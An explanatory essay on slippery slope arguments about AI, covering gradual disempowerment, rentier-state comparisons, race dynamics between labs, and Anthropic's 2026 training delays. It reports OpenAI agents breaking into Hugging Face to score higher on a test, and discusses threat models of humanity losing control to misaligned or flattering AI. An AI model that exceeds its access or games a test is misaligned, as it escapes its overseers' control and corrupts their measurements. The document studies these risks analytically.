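# Slippery slope arguments for AI caution: incremental deployment and gradual disempowerment

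## What makes a slippery slope argument sound or weak?

Someone making a slippery slope argument opposes a first step because they think it makes a much worse outcome more likely, by leading to further steps that are hard to stop. People have argued this way about euthanasia, censorship, gun registration and gene therapy. For AI, the worry is that small increases in what AI systems can do, and in what people hand over to them, add up to a loss of human control even though each step is acceptable by itself.

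A software team might start using an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, by letting it read the team's files. The agent's answers are useful, so the team lets it edit files too, with a person approving each change. Nearly every approval is routine, and some months later the agent edits files and runs commands without approval. Each step is a delegation, in which the team hands a task, a decision or the checking of a decision to an AI system. A critic might have objected to the read access at the outset. The critic would admit that reading files does no harm, but argue that reading leads to editing, that editing leads to running commands without approval, and that somewhere along the way the team stops being able to check the agent's work or manage without it.

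### The parts of the argument

The philosopher Douglas Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, reduces the slippery slope argument to six premises: (1) someone is considering a first step; (2) that step would lead to a second, the second to a third, and so on; (3) part of the sequence is a grey zone whose edges nobody can locate in advance; (4) the person can still stop until some point inside the grey zone; (5) past that point, they cannot stop; and (6) the last step is a catastrophe. The conclusion is that the person should not take the first step.

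Walton calls whatever pushes the person down the slope a "driver", and different drivers can act at different stages. In his main example, a father warns his daughter against taking heroin. Pleasure explains the early doses, and withdrawal symptoms the later ones. For the software team, the early driver is convenience. A later one might be that nobody has read the recent code closely enough to take the work back.

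The loss of control separates a slippery slope argument from an ordinary warning about consequences. "Do not give the agent read access, because it may leak the passwords in those files" is only a warning about consequences. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slope more broadly than Walton does, as any case where a decision you might like materially raises the probability that other people will later make a decision you oppose. This definition requires neither a grey zone nor an inevitable slide. It suits policy questions better because hardly anything in politics or business is inevitable.

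Slopes also differ in how the steps connect. On a causal slope, one step causes the next. On a logical slope, accepting one case removes the reason for refusing the next, because no principled line divides them. In the paradox of the heap, for example, taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. If the agent may fix a spelling mistake unasked, the same reasoning would let it fix a one-line bug, and then a ten-line one.

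The lack of a sharp boundary between two things does not by itself make them the same, and people live with arbitrary lines such as speed limits. A logical slope becomes dangerous when someone feels bound to treat like cases alike, as courts do. In *Texas v. Johnson*, an American flag-burning case that Walton discusses, Justice Brennan asked whether a government that could protect the national flag could also protect state flags, the presidential seal and the Constitution. A software team has no such duty to follow precedent.

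Even so, people do widen their categories to fit new cases. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, told psychology students about an invented Finnish scheme that protected land from building if it held an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 224 and 259 species had qualified, but areas with 114 and 149 had not. The students had to judge whether an area with 179 species qualified. One group also learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and another learned that an area with 218 had. In the first group, 11 of 15 students said the new area qualified, compared with none of 15 in the second.

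Two further groups read a slippery slope argument in which the housing lobby warned that protecting the extra area would lead to protecting the one with 179 species. They found the warning more convincing when the extra area had 194 species (a mean rating of 4) than when it had 218 (2.6). So the argument seemed stronger in the same condition in which other students did extend protection to the area with 179. The groups were small and judged only one step in a made-up case, so the result doesn't show how far a chain of such steps would go. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011), a later paper, links the effect to similarity. The more alike the two ends of a slope are, the more likely people are to put them in one category.

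For the agent, a one-line fix is much like a ten-line fix, but reading a file is different from changing it, and ordinary permission settings can enforce that difference. The boundary between reading and editing is therefore a candidate for a stopping point, a place between the first step and the end state where people could and would halt. It is only a candidate because the team might not halt there even though it could.

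### Why textbooks call it a fallacy

*Slippery Slope Arguments*, a current university textbook chapter by Jarrette and Daly, defines the form as the assertion, without clear evidence of how, that one step will unavoidably lead to a series of bad outcomes. By that definition, every slippery slope argument is bad. Many real examples fit the definition. When Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people in 2015, opponents called it the first step towards designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton regards this exchange as a stalemate, because the opponents named the first step and the final outcome but none of the steps between, and it was up to them to supply those.

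A deeper complaint about slippery slope arguments is that people can stop later. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, call this the automaton objection, because the person making the argument seems to treat future decision-makers as machines that cannot resist doing the wrong thing. *Value-impregnated factual claims and slippery-slope arguments* makes the same objection and adds that someone who already hates the end state may, for that reason, come to believe that the slide is likely. A company that earns money from the first step could have the opposite bias.

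Volokh answers the automaton objection by arguing that "If we can stop now, we can stop later" is true only if "we" means the same people, with the same preferences, both times. Even if there is a good place to draw a line between the first step and the end state, later voters, judges or managers may draw it further along.

Other writers have defended the form with less enthusiasm. Eric Lode, writing on legal reasoning in 1999, denied that slippery slope arguments share a single form. If he is right, they are hard to judge as a group. Corner and colleagues cite him for the view that the rationale for many of them comes from vague concepts and the fear of drawing arbitrary distinctions. In *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005), Hugh LaFollette accepts that slippery slopes are everywhere, since what people do shapes their characters and institutions and makes some futures more likely. But if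 slope arguments only pointed this out, he observes, they would be part of every moral assessment, so a critic has to show something more specific.

A slippery slope argument can be sound. Walton borrows a case from the philosopher J. A. Burgess in which a doctor must choose between two drugs. Drug A works better at first, but the patient will build up tolerance and eventually need a lethal dose, and switching mid-treatment is not realistic. Refusing drug A at the start is plainly right, because the dose increases have a known cause and the doctor can't rely on the usual option of changing course later.

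### How one step makes the next likelier

Volokh concedes that slopes would be rare if voters were fully rational and had unlimited time and single-peaked preferences, meaning that no one ranks the middle option last. Suppose 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want cameras with face recognition. The middle group can vote with the third group to install cameras and then with the first group to block face recognition.

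A first step can remove that safety by making the next one cheaper. In Volokh's example, which uses a different electorate, 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want plain cameras only, and 60% would like face recognition as well. But 30% of each of the last two groups think any system costs too much, so a vote on cameras with face recognition gets 42% and fails, while a vote on plain cameras gets 56% and passes. A few years later the cameras have been installed and paid for, and a proposal to add face recognition gets the full 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the people who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they most opposed.

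One step can also lead to the next by changing people's attitudes. The US Supreme Court once allowed police to record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use after the attacks of September 2001, both sides mostly argued about whether the new power resembled the old one, and few asked whether the old one had been right. Volokh thinks this is often reasonable, because people short of time treat a law's existence as evidence that somebody competent thought it through. He expects the effect to be strongest where the subject looks complicated and few people hold firm views beforehand.

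Some steps are also too small to provoke resistance. Volokh's example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters would not care, the press would give it little coverage, and anyone who fought hard against it would look like an extremist. A committed minority can win a series of such changes that it could not have won in a single vote.

None of this shows that the outcome is bad. The philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that if a mild step would lead later people to take an extreme one, that is some evidence in favor of the extreme step. Those people would probably take it because they believed it was right, and they would have experience of the mild step that people today lack. Before the abolition of slavery, one American preacher warned that freedom for Black people might lead to Black governors, legislators and judges. The forecast was reasonable, but the people who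 later opened those offices to Black people judged better than the preacher did.

Douglas allows two exceptions. The end state may be so clearly wrong that later approval could not redeem it, as with killing patients against their will, or the first step may damage later people's judgement or their power to act on it, as a first packet of cigarettes can. If the software team drops approvals after a year because it has measured how often the agent errs, it has learned something, but if it drops them because nobody was reading them any more, its later confidence is very weak evidence.

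### Putting numbers on a slope

In another experiment, Corner and colleagues gave sixty students short slippery slope arguments about topics such as identity cards and euthanasia, and varied how probable the slide looked and how bad the outcome was. The students rated an argument higher when the slide looked more probable and when the outcome was worse. This roughly matches decision theory, which weights an outcome's badness by its probability.

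It also bears on an objection from the philosopher David Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*. Enoch argues that slope arguments rely on people failing to keep to distinctions. People will then also fail to distinguish good slope arguments from bad ones, so they should not use slope arguments at all. The students did better than this objection predicts, but they were told how likely the slide was, which nobody knows in real disputes. Who makes the argument can also affect how people receive it, according to earlier work reviewed in *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025).

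As an illustration, not an estimate about AI, suppose an end state is ten steps away and each step has a 90% chance of following, whatever happened before. The chance of reaching the end state is then 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty steps, it falls to about 12%. A long chain of steps can therefore be unlikely as a whole even when each step sounds likely.

A chain of steps weakens less as it grows if each step makes the next more likely. The probability that matters for each link is its probability *given that the earlier steps have happened*. If the first link stays at 90% but each completed step raises the chance of the next to 98%, the whole chain has a probability of 0.9 × 0.98⁹, or about 75%. Drivers therefore matter a great deal to the argument, because without one the critic has to use the first calculation.

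Even a small probability can justify refusal if the end state is bad enough. The rule is to refuse the first step when

(probability of the end state with the step − probability without it) × cost of the end state > benefit of the step.

Suppose the step raises the probability of the end state from 2% to 3%, the end state would do 1,000 units of harm, and the step has a benefit of 5 units. The added expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, which is more than the benefit, so under the rule the step should be refused. If the probability rose only to 2.4%, the added expected harm would be 4 units and the step would be worth taking. The original 2% doesn't affect either result, because that risk remains even if the step is refused.

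The rule is easy to abuse. If someone sets the harm at a million units, a rise in probability of one thousandth of a percentage point is enough to rule out the step, though no one could estimate a rise that small. Refusing a step may also start a slippery slope. Volokh points out that societies accept some first steps, such as having a police force, despite knowing that these have sometimes led to bad outcomes.

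Taking a step with a safeguard against later ones is often better than taking it without one or refusing it. Volokh describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people reject a measure they like because they fear it will lead to another. A firm barrier against the later measure can fix this. For example, a constitutional right to own guns might make some gun owners more willing to accept registration. Likewise, the software team could let the agent edit files but lock the setting that lets it run commands without asking, so that no tired engineer can change it alone. The lock reduces how much the first step raises the probability of the bad outcome, and keeps most of the step's benefit.

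### Five tests

These points yield five questions for judging any slippery slope argument about AI, whether it concerns one team's agent or gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps.

1. Does a named mechanism back each link? "One thing leads to another" is not a mechanism. Falling costs, shifting attitudes and inattention to small changes are, provided there is evidence of them in the case at hand.
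2. What prevents people from stopping partway? The critic needs a reason why they could not halt, or would not, at the most obvious stopping point.
3. Can people undo the steps? A permission that the team can withdraw in an afternoon is a much smaller risk than one that has already cost it the skill to do the work.
4. How bad is the end state, and would it still look bad to well-informed people who had lived through the earlier steps?
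5. Would refusing the first step change the outcome? If the end state is about as likely either way, for instance because competitors will take the step regardless, the argument may describe a real danger and still give this team no reason to refuse.

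## How would small steps add up to a loss of human control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a slope might run for a whole society instead of one software team. A shorter version was presented in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In the paper's scenario, AI improves steadily, with no sudden jump in ability and no system plotting against people. Companies, governments and individuals keep replacing human work with AI because it is cheaper or better. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this alone could permanently end humanity's influence over its own future, and might even lead to extinction.

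Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
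4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one tends to spread.
6. If they all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually unable to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the need for human work. A coffee drinker can buy a cup because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because somebody else wants the drinker's work. None of these people has to care about the drinker. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because they have never seen a society without it. The lack of such a society also makes the claim hard to test.

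Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a scenario in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which leads to a slow catastrophe. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" account of AI risk (2024), many smaller harms wear down economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

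### From wages to votes

The clearest chain of steps in the paper begins when firms hand tasks to AI and people's share of income falls. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, predicts that people will compete for work with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents.

Wages might not fall at first. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, a technology that reduced workers' share of income would still raise their wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow for a while and then collapse shortly before full automation. Good pay in the early years would therefore be weak evidence about the long-term outcome.

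The collapse depends on AI eventually doing nearly everything people can do. The paper says to take this seriously because earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left the harder ones to people, whereas AI could do both. But it doesn't try to show that progress will get that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The assumption matters because a society with failing institutions might struggle to keep building better AI.

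As wages shrink, people pay less income tax, and the state comes to depend on taxes from AI profits. Suppose a hypothetical government raises 100 units of tax, 80 from people's wages and spending and 20 from company profits. If it neglects schools and hospitals so badly that people earn and spend a quarter less, it loses 20 units. If 90 units come from AI profits and 10 from people, the same neglect costs it 2.5 units.

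Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A rentier state, by contrast, gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Its rulers need less from citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

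*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to AI and urges governments to pass a tax on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It also says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long spent oil money on their citizens while giving them little say. The situation of these citizens looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute.

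Norway is the usual counterexample. *Resolving the automation paradox* notes that it is rich in minerals, democratic, and puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. The rentier comparison is therefore better evidence that easy revenue keeps democracy from developing than that it destroys an existing one, and most of the countries now building advanced AI are already democracies.

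AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on people more than oil does. An oil-rich ruler still needs human police, soldiers and clerks, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. If AI does those jobs and can predict unrest, the ruler also loses that reason for restraint.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but they worry that politicians will come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, for drafting them and even for knowing what the law is, so that votes change less and less. They make a good case that it would become easier for governments to ignore voters. They come closer to assuming that governments would then do so in countries with courts, parties and a free press.

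### Remedies that shift the burden

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages but make people depend on the state. This would happen just when the state has less reason to listen to them, because it no longer needs their money. They call this "shifting the burden."

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that protecting human control over one part of society can weaken it in another. A government that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens gains power over what they see and think. Giving voters more direct control over the state leaves the state more exposed to AI's influence if AI-made media has already changed what voters want. The economy, the state and culture also influence one another in harmful ways without AI. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes.

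Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, suggests a way around the problem with redistribution. The state could give everyone a sum of money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on each year's budget.

Kulveit's general answer to proposals based on ownership is that property rights also depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson replies that this is already true. Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, responds that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Davidson's scheme would make people less dependent on the government's yearly choices, but they would have nothing to fall back on if the government seized their investments.

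### Culture without human carriers

The paper's argument about culture draws on the study of cultural evolution. Some ideas spread from person to person despite doing harm, but an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and pass on ideas themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human believers.

Davidson thinks this is a good point, but says that people with money would still decide which cultural products succeed. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it also influences the demand. He cites anonymous social media accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power, which influence right-wing debate in the United States. Davidson notes that, unlike those account holders, AI systems producing culture would have human owners. Human ownership protects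 people in general only if the owners want something other than attention and profit, and many media companies today don't.

### Who would own the machines?

Davidson's main objection is that people would still have income if wages disappeared. People own companies, land and shares, so they would receive the profits from AI, and they could have AI invest the money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the systems' running costs, and governments could tax the rest.

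Davidson thinks the likely end state is power concentration, in which a few owners and officials keep control and most people lose it. He accepts that this could happen gradually, through the mechanisms in the paper and without anyone planning it, but he doubts that the owners and officials would lose power too. He guesses that if people solved alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably did what their developers and users wanted, *everyone* losing power would be about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

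The researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, is far more worried. He sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Both figures are personal judgements.

Kulveit gives two reasons why ownership might not protect people. First, owners can easily hold the wrong assets during a rapid change. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs. Second, people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer sets them or decides how they are spent.

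A critic of the second example pointed out that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those precedents in mind. This weakens the comparison, since Kulveit needs a case in which the powerful failed to notice or resist their loss of power. The aristocrats are a better fit, though they lost power to other humans.

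Another critic asked how shareholders would ever lose their purchasing power. Douglas had said that he has very little sense of what his own stocks are doing, and that many chief executives do not understand most of what goes on in their companies. But shareholders already lack this understanding and still receive the profits. Douglas thinks serious disempowerment is possible even if the usual protections never fully fail. He expects the weakest protection to be AI's lack of legal rights. If AI systems could own property, profits would no longer have to go to a person.

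Kulveit expects government AI to serve the state as an institution, not the individuals who run it. He argues that the alternative, AI loyal to one person such as the president, would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight. Davidson asks why officials would not notice and change the system's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's stated aims, such as protecting its people. Answering him would require showing how an institution's interests come to differ from those of everyone in it, which the paper describes only in general terms.

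### Why would good advisers not warn people?

Critics of "Gradual Disempowerment" think the worst outcomes would be hard to reach. They argue that if alignment works, people could ask an AI whether they are losing control and what to do about it. A politician could also win votes by promising to stop funding AI projects while citizens go hungry.

Douglas answers that some politicians already leave harmful systems in place. Another author adds that leaders often choose bad advisers, and that a warning does not remove the temptation. An owner might knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then gives their estate to an AI. If enough people took such deals, the others would have to do the same to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to split the gains.

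These answers work better for relative than for absolute disempowerment. Davidson himself thinks advisers would be more likely to warn people about a future in which everyone dies than about one that is much worse than it could have been. Voters might not notice their share of influence falling while their incomes were rising, but they would notice a food shortage.

### Would a peaceful loss of power be bad?

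In a comment on Kulveit's post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett questions whether losing relative power would be bad for humans. He argues that the aristocracy lost relative power during the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Similarly, humans could own land and investments, trade with AI systems, and live like comfortable retirees, protected by law. AI systems might also have interests that count morally.

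Ian Turner replied that human laws might not bind AI systems much more capable than humans, just as a chimpanzee law could not have kept humans out of chimpanzee habitat. He also argued that AI systems would earn higher returns on capital than humans, and so would eventually own all capital.

Suppose people own 99% of all capital and earn 5% a year, while AI systems own 1% and earn 10%, and everyone reinvests everything. After about 99 years, the AI systems own half of all capital, although human wealth has grown about 125-fold. So Barnett can be right that people need not become poorer, even if Turner is right that they would lose their dominant position. But the example assumes that AI systems own capital, and that people cannot get the same returns by letting AI manage their money.

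Davidson goes further and says that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to do so might be a grave mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview from a career advice organisation, also accepts that a society run by benevolent AI might look like a utopia. It warns that people might hand over control unintentionally and in a way few of them would endorse.

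There is less disagreement if people can take back the decisions they hand to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the disempowerment of surviving humans as permanent only if they lose their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and rules. By that standard, a city that lets AI run its buses has not lost control if the council can still replace the system.

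### The missing scenario

80,000 Hours illustrates the whole slope with a short scenario. A financial firm's AI traders outperform its human rivals, and the rivals adopt AI too. Later, a company board overrules its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. Each of these events is easy to imagine. But the scenario is vague about how people go from losing out when they overrule AI to being unable to overrule it, which is the step critics challenge most.

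Davidson tried to write the missing part himself. In his version, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned. They give users a little of what they want and use the rest of their resources for ends that no human values. People who refuse to use these systems fall behind. Many others come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the future, and prefer systems that tell them so. Nobody has to die, and leaders who are still comfortable have little reason to make painful deals with their rivals. In the end, more than 99% of resources go to things worthless to people.

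He found this story coherent, but thought cultural change on that scale unlikely. The story also requires AI to stay partly misaligned for years, even though people could put millions of AI researchers to work on the problem. He then considered a version in which alignment is solved but companies choose not to sell truthful AI, because customers like flattery and honest systems make the companies look bad. He found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that market pressure against truthfulness would be strong enough to block every warning. Companies would need truthful AI for their own work, and their employees would want it too.

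## Why might nobody stop partway?

Davidson and other critics expect people to notice they are losing control and stop. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, because they expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind companies that give it up, and states to feel the same pressure from rival states. These are race dynamics, in which competition makes each company or state take a risk it would rather nobody took. Volokh's answer to "we can stop later" was that later decision-makers may want different things, but under race dynamics they may carry on even if they all want to stop.

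### A game with two firms

Suppose two competing firms use AI agents, and each must decide whether to keep paying people to review the agents' work. The table gives one firm's payoff. The other firm faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps review** | 3 | 1 |
| **Firm drops review** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival keeps review, the firm earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. So the firm drops review either way, and so does the rival. Both earn 2, although both would have earned 3 if both had kept review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies.

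The result can change if the firms play repeatedly. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A firm that drops review first gains 1 in that round but earns 2 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 1 each time. If each round counts *d* times as much as the one before it, the later losses add up to d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d), which is at least 1 when *d* is at least 0.5. So the firms can both keep review if each round counts at least half as much as the one before it.

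The weight *d* depends on how patient the firms are and whether they expect a next round. A firm that thinks the current generation of AI will settle the market for good has little reason to care about later rounds. Secrecy also makes cheating more attractive. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, *d* has to be at least 0.71 to deter cheating. Even patient firms can get stuck with no review, since neither gains by being the only one to bring it back.

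### A race to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest with a single prize, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

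If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is total safety. Here e is the enmity between teams, and μ is how much skill matters, relative to cutting corners, in deciding who wins. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%, while five teams each choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If the enmity is halved, two teams both choose total safety. The risk also grows as μ falls, because winning then depends more on cutting corners.

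Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about capabilities. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether the teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

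Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach these levels step by step, each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others' cuts. That would be a slippery slope driven by rivalry. But the model leaves out regulators, agreements and second chances.

They do not consider what would happen if one team publicly committed to total safety, but it can be worked out from their assumptions. In the two-team example with unknown capabilities, a rival that believed the promise would face less competition and do best by raising its own safety to about 0.82. The risk of disaster would fall from 50% to about 12%, and the committed team would be better off too. With five teams, the other four would still be racing one another, so the risk would fall only from 80% to about 75%, and the committed team would almost never win. Restraint by one team can therefore reduce the risk far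 more when it has a single rival than when it has several.

### One company's restraint in 2026

The AI field is fairly crowded. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which the organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement later criticised. Anthropic then argued for a joint mechanism. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure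 not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

Companies sometimes slowed down on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a test. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft.

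Anthropic's delay of one training run probably postponed dangerous capabilities very little, because the company carried on with the rest of its research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone these capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

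Another of Amodei's measures, which might do more, is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little by waiting because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likened the 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h.

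All these estimates measure time, which was only part of the purpose. If the six weeks make it harder to steal Anthropic's models, they may be worth more than 2 or 3 days. Investors didn't seem to punish the company either. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

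One company can hold back a little, but outsiders struggle to tell how much it is really holding back. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of its usual cycle. A company can also withdraw a promise it made alone, as Anthropic did in February.

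Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60% chance when a rival does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. These numbers are only illustrative. Any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody stops.

Amodei believes responsible practices can spread between companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top." It would weaken the race dynamics if it worked for burdensome measures as well as easy ones, but his evidence is his own experience of hiring. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole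 field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the commercial race but objects to letting the winning company set the pace.

### Would people push back?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment portray the public as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back. For example, workers who lose their jobs might join unions or vote for parties that promise to restrict AI, and people who feel that AI is limiting their freedom might resist it.

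He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls both the technology and public debate about it. A single worldwide slide therefore seems unlikely to him. He adds that even the expectation of very powerful AI could change society enough to redirect the technology, which he calls a "social singularity." If so, warnings about disempowerment could help prevent disempowerment. But he also expects a counter-movement, because people whose jobs depend on AI companies would have reason to defend those companies.

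Jedlička's main historical cases are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. He grants that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry went on mechanising. The cases are good evidence that people resist when machines threaten their living, but they don't give much reason to think that resistance stops the machines. The Luddites lost even though employers still needed workers and the state still needed human soldiers.

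Jedlička also mentions the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which supports his argument better. The writers demanded rules on the use of AI and won some of them. He points out that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. But the writers had leverage because the studios could not make their programmes without them.

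Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. They discuss strikes, boycotts, unions and protest, and argue that these will weaken as employers and governments come to need people less. Jedlička therefore overstates his case when he says that they ignore feedback in the other direction. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that differences between countries may not help. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least say.

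Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also grants that although societies have often corrected course, the ones that survived may have been lucky, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He gives good reasons to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but weaker reasons to doubt the outcome those scenarios describe.

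### Few actors and a slow problem

Davidson is less worried about competition because he thinks few people would need to agree. A handful of companies and states lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and the leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, as in the repeated version of the two-firm game. He also expects truthful AI advisers to make bargaining easier.

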